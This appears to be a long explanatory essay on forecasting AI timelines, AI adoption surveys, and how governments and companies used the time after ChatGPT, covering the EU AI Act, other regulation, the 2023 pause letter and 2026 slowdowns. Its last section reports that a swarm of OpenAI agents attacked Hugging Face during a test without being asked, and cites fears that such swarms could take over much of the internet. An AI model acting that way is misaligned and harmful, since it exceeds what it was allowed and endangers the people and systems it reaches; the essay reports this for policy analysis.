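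Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives a general reason to set the number fairly high. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a program could win at chess without methods that carry over to much else. He read the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go differently, because its methods looked more general. ChatGPT's success is harder than Deep Blue's to attribute to people overestimating a task's difficulty, since the same model could also write code and answer questions about law.

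### Changing one's mind in advance

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, argues that people who expect a future model to alarm them should be more worried already. In the spring of 2023 he had noticed that when a company releases a better model, many people who weren't worried about AI become worried after trying it. This makes sense for anyone who hadn't expected such a good model so soon, but better models were plainly coming. Carlsmith is writing about the chance that AI with the wrong goals destroys humanity or permanently takes away people's control of their future. The same reasoning applies to any probability, including those in a timeline.

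It rests on a rule about averages. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. The civil servant obeys this rule. In January she gave a 20% chance to seeing a ChatGPT-like system by the end of the year (0.12 + 0.08), which would take her to 60%. She gave an 80% chance to seeing none, and in that case she should drop to 10%. The average is

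0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

which is where she started. Her original estimate therefore already allowed for the surprise. And had 2022 ended without a ChatGPT, she should have halved her probability of fast progress, although few people revise a forecast because of a launch that didn't happen.

The rule allows someone to predict the direction of a change. A voter who is 99% sure that her candidate has won expects the newspaper to make her 100% sure. That likely small rise is balanced by a small chance that her confidence will fall very far.

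Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But before GPT-6 exists, she may find it hard to imagine and use 20% instead of 50%, which lowers her overall estimate to 18%. If GPT-6 then arrives and frightens her, her estimate rises from 18% to 50%, when by her own earlier numbers it should have risen only to 20%. The other 30 points come from her failure to predict how she would react to something she had expected to see.

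He found a version of this mistake in his own work. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates imply a slightly under 8% chance of catastrophe if that AI exists. He would therefore have to be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe even when faced with machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, but he expected to be much more frightened than that.

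The rule also limits how far people should expect their estimates to move. If there is a chance q that a probability p will later be x times as large, the average of the later probabilities is at least q·x·p. That average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. The chance of ever doubling an estimate is therefore at most 50%, and the chance of multiplying it by ten is at most 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of catastrophe at one in five million, and someone who agrees should expect at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever raising that estimate to 0.2%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should think it very unlikely that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

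Officials often say they will act when the evidence is better, for example when leading journals publish on a risk or more experts speak up. Carlsmith responds by asking how likely they are to get that evidence. If an official sees a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years, and the paper would raise his estimate of the risk to 1%, he can't consistently put the risk below 0.1% today. He may still have good reasons to wait, such as the downsides of acting. But if he is nearly certain what he will see from the next model, he loses time and learns almost nothing by waiting for it.

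Some people can reasonably expect their worry to grow. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and there is a sign after one mile if there is no waterfall. One waterfall in ten is large enough to kill. The risk of death is 8% at the start, and it will probably rise to 10% when the sign fails to appear. A person who thinks that AGI is likely to come and likely to be safe is in the same position. But the rise is only two percentage points, and the missing sign alone would not justify a jump to 50%.

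### Whether ChatGPT was a fire alarm

Carlsmith knew the scaling laws and had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first tried the latest ones, part of him still thought "fire alarm". The phrase is Yudkowsky's, and it has a more exact meaning than it seems to.

Yudkowsky starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when they began to cough. Each student was looking at the others to see whether it was an emergency while trying to look calm.

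Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, which usually turns out to be a drill or a fault. People leave the building for the bell because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky claims that AI will produce many warning signs, but that experts will be able to argue about every one until very near the end, and no event will serve as the bell by making it common knowledge that the time to act has come.

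In Yudkowsky's historical cases, even the people best placed to know misjudged how close an invention was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that the date of an invention depends on what the leading team knows, and that most experts are not on that team. GPT-4 fits this well, because for seven months after its training ended, nearly every AI researcher was forecasting without knowledge of the best existing model. The cases are selected, though, and as he partly concedes, other inventors made similarly long forecasts that turned out to be right or too short.

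In the Metaculus discussion, Chris Leong suggested that the sudden fall in forecast dates might itself be the fire alarm. One participant replied that most governments didn't know Metaculus existed, but thought they might pay more attention to a YouGov poll from early April 2023, in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Another objected that an alarm is still ringing even if everyone in the room is deaf. But the smoke experiment was about what people do, and on that reading a signal without a response isn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. A third view was that there had been many alarms, and people were ignoring them as office workers often ignore the bell. Greg Colbourn thought the first had rung inside DeepMind in 2017 or OpenAI in 2020, where hardly anyone could hear it.

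ChatGPT partly served as a public alarm about AI. In 2017 Yudkowsky expected that respectable people would start saying AGI might be ten years off only very soon before it arrived, if even then. By the end of 2023 Hinton and Bengio had both said similar things in public without losing their standing. So either advanced AI was much closer than most forecasters thought, or Yudkowsky had overestimated how long embarrassment would keep people quiet. But his prediction that experts would still disagree after every milestone has held so far. LeCun and Marcus were still disputing the significance of the newest language models in September 2026.

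On Yudkowsky's theory, every sign is arguable, so the theory is hard to refute before the end, which is a little too convenient for him. His practical advice requires fewer assumptions. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, nobody would wait until year twenty-nine to start thinking about it. People who propose to wait should at least have a schedule of what they will start and when. A reader of his essay added that schools use drills to teach children to respond to a fire alarm. An arbitrary milestone might work as an alarm if governments had agreed beforehand what they would do when a model passed it.

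### Reacting too much

A vivid event can also move an estimate too far, for example when someone counts the same evidence twice. In the civil servant's calculation, ChatGPT is six times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, which turns her odds from 1 to 4 into 6 to 4. Over the next two weeks, she reads an excited column and sees that forecasters on a website have moved their dates. If the columnist and the forecasters were reacting to the same launch, they have told her almost nothing new. If she treats even one of their reactions as new evidence as strong as the launch itself, her odds become 36 to 4, and she is 90% sure of fast progress because of one chatbot.

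The strong feelings people have when something is close may also be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she boards. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. He still trusts his later self on AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He also notes that people sometimes react less than they had expected. When a machine does something once thought impossible, it happens in an ordinary setting, and people quickly get used to it.

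Adjusting too much to a surprise can do harm. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that it now has 55% more radiologists than when he spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. If hospitals had followed his advice, patients would now face a shortage of radiologists.

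Disappointing news about AI can sway people in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and many readers turned to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that expects AI's effects to arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor were uneasy about their new supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they ask how good anyone's evidence can have been if one product release was enough to change their mind. They add that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against their view either.

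After ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd appears to have made one of these mistakes, moving its dates slightly too far in 2023, and AI researchers the other, not moving theirs far enough. A forecaster can guard against both by writing down what she expects beforehand, then reacting only to the difference between that and what happens. Few people do this. At a conference before 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored in the 50s or 60s on the schemas, and within months someone had reached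 about 70%.

### Slack at the median and at the 10% year

How much did the surprise of 2023 cost a government in time? The answer depends on which year the government was planning for. Take a safeguard that needs 6.6 years, about as long as the European Union's AI Act will have taken from first proposal to its main rules for high-risk systems, and use the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys as the date of need. For a planner who works from the median in 2022, the slack is

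2060 − 2022 − 6.6 = 31.4 years

The other three results follow in the same way:

| The planner works from | Slack in 2022 | Slack in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median year (2060, then 2047) | 31.4 years | 17.4 years | −14.0 |
| The 10% year (2029, then 2027) | 0.4 years | −2.6 years | −3.0 |

(One year of each change is just the year that passed between the surveys.)

Someone planning around the median forecast lost fourteen years but could still have put off the work until 2040. Someone planning around the 10% forecast lost only three years, but she had little time to spare. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she had to start within about five months to finish by her deadline. After the 2023 survey she could no longer finish in time, so she needed a safeguard that took less time to build, or a temporary one to use until the work was done.

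The choice of row matters more than the change between the columns. Moving from the median to the 10% year removes 31 years of slack in 2022 and 20 in 2023, while the surprise removed 14 at the median. A ministry that spent 2023 arguing about whether the experts' median had really moved would have done better to decide how large a chance of being late it could accept. That decision depends on the harm and the cost of the safeguard, and the ministry could have made it in 2020.

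The date of HLMI only approximates when a safeguard will be needed, and for many safeguards it is too late. A model could help a criminal break into a power company's computers long before HLMI. If a country needs the safeguard five years before HLMI, all four figures fall by five years, and the 10% planner was already 4.6 years late in 2022. The survey dates are also shaky because question wording and averaging affect every figure from those surveys, and the 10% years are no more reliable than the medians.

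### Whether capability is the wrong clock

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a capability such as HLMI into the formula. In their view, AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, which happens only after a long series of slow steps following invention. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide these steps into four stages: new methods, such as language models; products built on them, such as a code editor; early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps for themselves; and the adaptation of organisations, habits and laws. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Organisations can be slow to adapt even when everyone involved knows the drawbacks of delay, as in US air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

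If they are right, a surprise in the laboratory is weak evidence of how much time society has, and forecasters' repeated mistakes about capabilities matter less. They observe that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate on the technology but mostly wrong on its social effects. They conclude that governments should build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and respond to harms that nobody predicted, because even a good forecast of capabilities wouldn't have shown which harms to expect.

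Surveys of American firms give their view some support. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, at least three years after ChatGPT's release, 17% to 20% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports 32% when firms are weighted by employment, which counts large firms more heavily. Use was often narrow, with 57% of the firms that used AI doing so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

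The trend is harder to read than the level, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function", which includes an office worker drafting emails with AI. On the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Yet in November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business use had stalled, citing an employment-weighted share that had recently slipped by a percentage point to 11%. Both accounts may be accurate, since a year of rapid growth can end in a few flat months. Within weeks, the new question produced a figure almost three times as high as 11%, but Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump between the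 two versions as growth.

Firms' plans have predicted their use of AI fairly well over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they would be using AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that. In the first half of 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using it six months later.

Other surveys get much higher numbers because they sample different groups. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*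 (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, and these businesses are probably more ambitious than most.

| Who uses AI in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, in any business function (U.S. Census Bureau) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Firms weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
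| Workers, generative AI for their jobs (Federal Reserve) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms, according to their executives (@IT) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Small businesses from one training programme (The Tribune) | August 2026 | 86% |

The surveys give different figures for how many firms use AI, but those that measure how deeply firms use it have similar results. Executives in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% of them never used it. About nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and nearly as many reported none on productivity. Only 15% of the small businesses had fully built AI into their core operations. Someone judging only by ChatGPT's user count would have expected deeper use and larger effects.

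Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between having access to a capability and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Some of their other evidence now looks weaker. In 2025 they noted that ChatGPT had taken about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, as a sign that fast early growth doesn't last, but it now has 1.2 billion weekly users. They also accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that effects that arrive gradually may still be unlike those of any earlier technology, so slow adoption in the first few years is weak evidence of how far the change will eventually go.

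The larger problem for planning is that average use is the right guide to timing for retraining schemes, and perhaps tax policy, but not for safeguards that must be ready when a company trains or releases a model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that people used to have years to get used to a new technology while prices fell, but no longer do, because companies can now give a new capability to everyone at once. And if a single group can do great harm with a capability, it matters little that four in five firms have yet to adopt it.

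### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a different way to measure the time available to prepare for harms of that last kind. She starts with two trends. Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, but once a model has reached some level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later.

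Governments can therefore keep track of the most advanced systems by watching a few very large data centres. Keeping one particular ability out of everyone's hands is much harder, because more people can afford it every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a field. She thinks permanent control of that kind would fail, and that attempting it would do great damage to freedom.

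She would rather use the delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help hospitals and power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as rough suggestions, since she isn't a specialist in computer security or biosecurity.

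A society can lengthen the buffer by making it end later or start sooner. Companies can delay wide availability, which ends the buffer, by holding back open models, which anyone can download and run. Toner favours modest delays of this sort and says that open equivalents of the best private models already arrive only after months or years. Testing can start the buffer sooner by showing that a capability is on its way. On that measure, she thought one buffer was already running by early 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices real help in making known biological weapons.

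The length of the delay determines which safeguards can be ready in time. Suppose tests give one year's warning before a capability appears, and open models match it two years after it appears. That makes a buffer of three years, enough to build a stockpile that takes two. If open models catch up in six months, the buffer shrinks to a year and a half and the stockpile is late. A general estimate of how far open models trail the best private ones is only a rough guide, since the lag may be different for the capability that matters. The delay also doesn't protect anyone if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises. She doesn't apply the buffer idea to AI systems that escape human control, since the danger could then come from the frontier model itself.

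A buffer also helps only people who know it has begun. Schools, publishers and legislators could have used the months between GPT-4's training and its release to prepare, but almost none of them knew the model existed.

With a well-publicised buffer, the year HLMI arrives would hardly matter for a safeguard that takes a year or two, because work could begin when tests showed the capability coming. A law that takes 6.6 years wouldn't fit into the example's three-year buffer, so legislators would have to begin 3.6 years before the first warning, relying on a forecast.

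## What governments and companies did with the time after 2022

The European Union's AI Act will have taken 6.6 years to get from its first proposal to the date its main rules for high-risk systems take effect. Lawmakers spent about half of that time writing it, and the rest is a waiting period that they have already extended once. Other governments started later and finished sooner, but mostly with narrower measures or ones that the next government could cancel. The leading AI companies didn't slow down in 2023, when thousands of people asked them to, but OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in 2026.

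### The EU AI Act by date

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Large language models fit this scheme badly because the same model can rank applicants, mark exams and write poems, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends.

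EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet. The governments had been discussing general-purpose AI systems for months before ChatGPT launched, and the position they adopted six days after the launch covered these systems. Parliament went further in June 2023, adding duties for foundation models, its term for large models that other companies build products on. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should be enough for such models. Parliament and the Council agreed on binding duties in December.

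| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Governments agree a position that covers general-purpose systems | 20 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
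| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply | 75 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into other products apply | 87 |

The surprise of 2022 therefore changed the contents of the AI Act but didn't start it. Developers of general-purpose models now have to meet transparency and copyright duties. If training took over 10^25 calculations, they have further duties, including notifying the Commission and keeping the model safe and secure (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many. But developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have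 two more years to comply, so one who released a model in March 2023 has until August 2027.

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties, though it says most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

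The Act was originally meant to regulate high-risk systems, but the rules for them take effect last. The European Commission's first official timetable, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, gave August 2027 as the date for full roll-out. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package and rushed them through so that they would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments took effect six days before that deadline. The postponement took eight months to pass, compared with thirty-nine for the Act. The Commission's revised timetable ends in August 2028.

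One reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards and guidelines that turn the law's general requirements into something an engineer can check. This explanation comes from *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by the standards body Danish Standards. In 2023 the Commission had asked European standards organisations to finish the standards by April 2025. AI's speed probably wasn't the cause, because software that ranks job applicants would have needed standards at any pace of progress. In terms of the slack formula, the safeguard took longer than expected.

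The same amendments show that the EU can act quickly on a narrow question. They ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The bans begin on 2 December 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, about a year after the Commission proposed the package.

### China, the United States and Britain

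China was much faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The regulator could build on its existing rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, reuse its register of algorithms, and act without a parliament's approval.

Four months was still enough time for companies and researchers to get the draft changed. It had required developers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which isn't possible with any language model. The final rules instead require effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Both versions require content to reflect "core socialist values". Much of China's quick regulation covered what a chatbot may say, which is easier to write rules for than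 what a future model might be able to do.

In the United States, President Biden's administration announced in July 2023 that it was preparing an executive order, and he signed it on 30 October. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their plans and safety test results to the government, starting within 90 days. The threshold was ten times the European one, and a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 would have been below it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, when the reporting duty had been in force for just under a year. He could do so at once because Biden had created the duty without Congress.

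Britain chose to build expertise before writing any law. It set up a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. A year later the two institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

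That is quick work for a new kind of public body, and it produced the kind of early warning that Toner's adaptation buffers depend on. But the institutes relied on companies giving them access and on governments staying interested. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but has not yet introduced a bill.

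### American states and Congress

With little federal law on AI, states wrote their own laws. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of very large models to test them for dangerous abilities and be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

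Colorado adopted broad rules against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but they never took effect. The state postponed them, then replaced them in May 2026, about six weeks before they were due to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the replacement relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements.

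The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but that December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The industry argues that dozens of different state laws raise costs. An economist at CCIA, its trade group, estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

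Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates only from July 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as Biden's order. After Democrats won both houses in November, one of the bill's two authors began rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

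Here are the main measures in order of speed:

| Measure | First proposed | Binding from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| United States, reports under Biden's order (revoked January 2025) | July 2023 | January 2024 | 6 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| EU, bans on AI-generated sexual images | November 2025 | December 2026 | 12 |
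| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2025 | 32 |
| EU, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | – | – |
| Britain, law on the most powerful models | July 2024 | – | – |

The starting and ending dates involve some judgement. California's figure becomes 23 months if counted from the bill that the governor vetoed, and the EU's general-purpose duties have taken 44 months if counted until the power to enforce them begins. The measures also require very different things, so China's much shorter time doesn't show that it regulates AI better than the EU. The table does indicate that regulation need not take six years. A government can have a narrow rule within a year if it already has an agency to run it.

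### Public and legislative attention

Public concern about AI rose after ChatGPT's launch, though not straight away. The Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the launch. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it stayed at about half in the 2024 and 2025 surveys. In the eight months before August 2023, ChatGPT spread, GPT-4 came out and well-known researchers began to talk about extinction, but Pew's surveys don't show which of these mattered most.

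Politicians' mentions of AI also rose by about three-quarters, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to the AI Index's count of legislative proceedings in 49 countries. But politicians can mention AI or introduce a bill without passing a law. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which 131 became law.

By November 2026 AI had become an election issue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI and data centres, so voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI would both have said yes, though they may want quite different laws.

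Four years passed between ChatGPT's release and that election. AI drew attention in the United States well before any federal law, so lack of interest can't fully explain the delay.

### Two dilemmas for regulators

Part of the explanation is a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could not reasonably have been expected to plan for traffic jams and smog.

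The AI Act's first draft, written in 2021, set detailed rules for software that ranked job applicants, which already existed. It covered general-purpose models in much less detail, though they soon became the centre of the debate. Strict rules would also affect many more customers and investors now than in 2022, when OpenAI was a small company with a research preview. More than a billion people now use its product every week, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

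Since governments will often be wrong, Collingridge wanted them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep technologies flexible for as long as possible, rather than give up or regulate everything early. The EU's separate, dated stages fit this advice in one respect, because lawmakers could change the high-risk rules before anyone had to obey them, though the change they made was to postpone them.

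The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), commissioned at the Bletchley summit and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve in sudden leaps, so officials may have to decide about a risk before there is much scientific evidence for it. If they act early, the measure may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. Collingridge's problem is that a technology gets harder to control as it spreads. The evidence dilemma can arise even if control gets no harder, because researching a risk may take longer than building the next model.

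Waiting can make sense if a late rule would still prevent enough of the harm. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 20, and there is a 10% chance that the harm is real. Acting now is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. The government could instead wait a year, learn for certain whether the harm is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. If the late rule still prevents 15 units of harm, waiting is worth 0.1 × (15 − 1) = 1.4, which is better than acting now. If it prevents only 5, waiting is worth 0.4, which is worse. The two choices are equal if it prevents 11.

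An official who says "we need more evidence" is assuming that the evidence will come soon and that a late rule will still be mostly effective. Both assumptions are plausible for software that ranks job applicants, since a court can compensate an applicant later. The second is doubtful for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The report mentions a middle course, in which governments and companies agree in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, so that they lose less time once the evidence arrives.

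### The pause letter of March 2023

When regulation is slow, another way to gain time is to slow the technology. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose it if the developers didn't agree quickly.

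The letter also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit, while policymakers worked on new regulators, ways to mark AI-generated content, and liability for harm. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

No laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was still training its next large model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No model clearly stronger than GPT-4 reached the public during the six months the letter had asked for, more likely because rivals were still catching up than because laboratories were complying.

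Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers whose work the letter cited replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected people whom AI companies were already harming. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, publicly discussed why they thought the pause was a bad idea. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Ng said that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them halt a technology they didn't understand would be terrible policy.

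Three years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria.

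His argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but that was only half of what the letter proposed. Lawmakers and standards bodies could have started work without waiting for a more deceptive model. The better objection to that half of the proposal is that six months is short compared with how long they take. In the earlier slack example, the planner working from the 10% year was 2.6 years short in 2023, and six more months would still have left her 2.1 years short.

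### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 the people asking for more time included those who ran AI laboratories. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development while research and institutions caught up. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. That same month, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier was "sort of paused" by August. He compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag but noted that there were no formal agreements to slow down.

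Amodei called for such agreements in his September essay. He said he had changed his mind because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a similar but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He guessed that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, researchers could use today's models to learn how to build safer ones.

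His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

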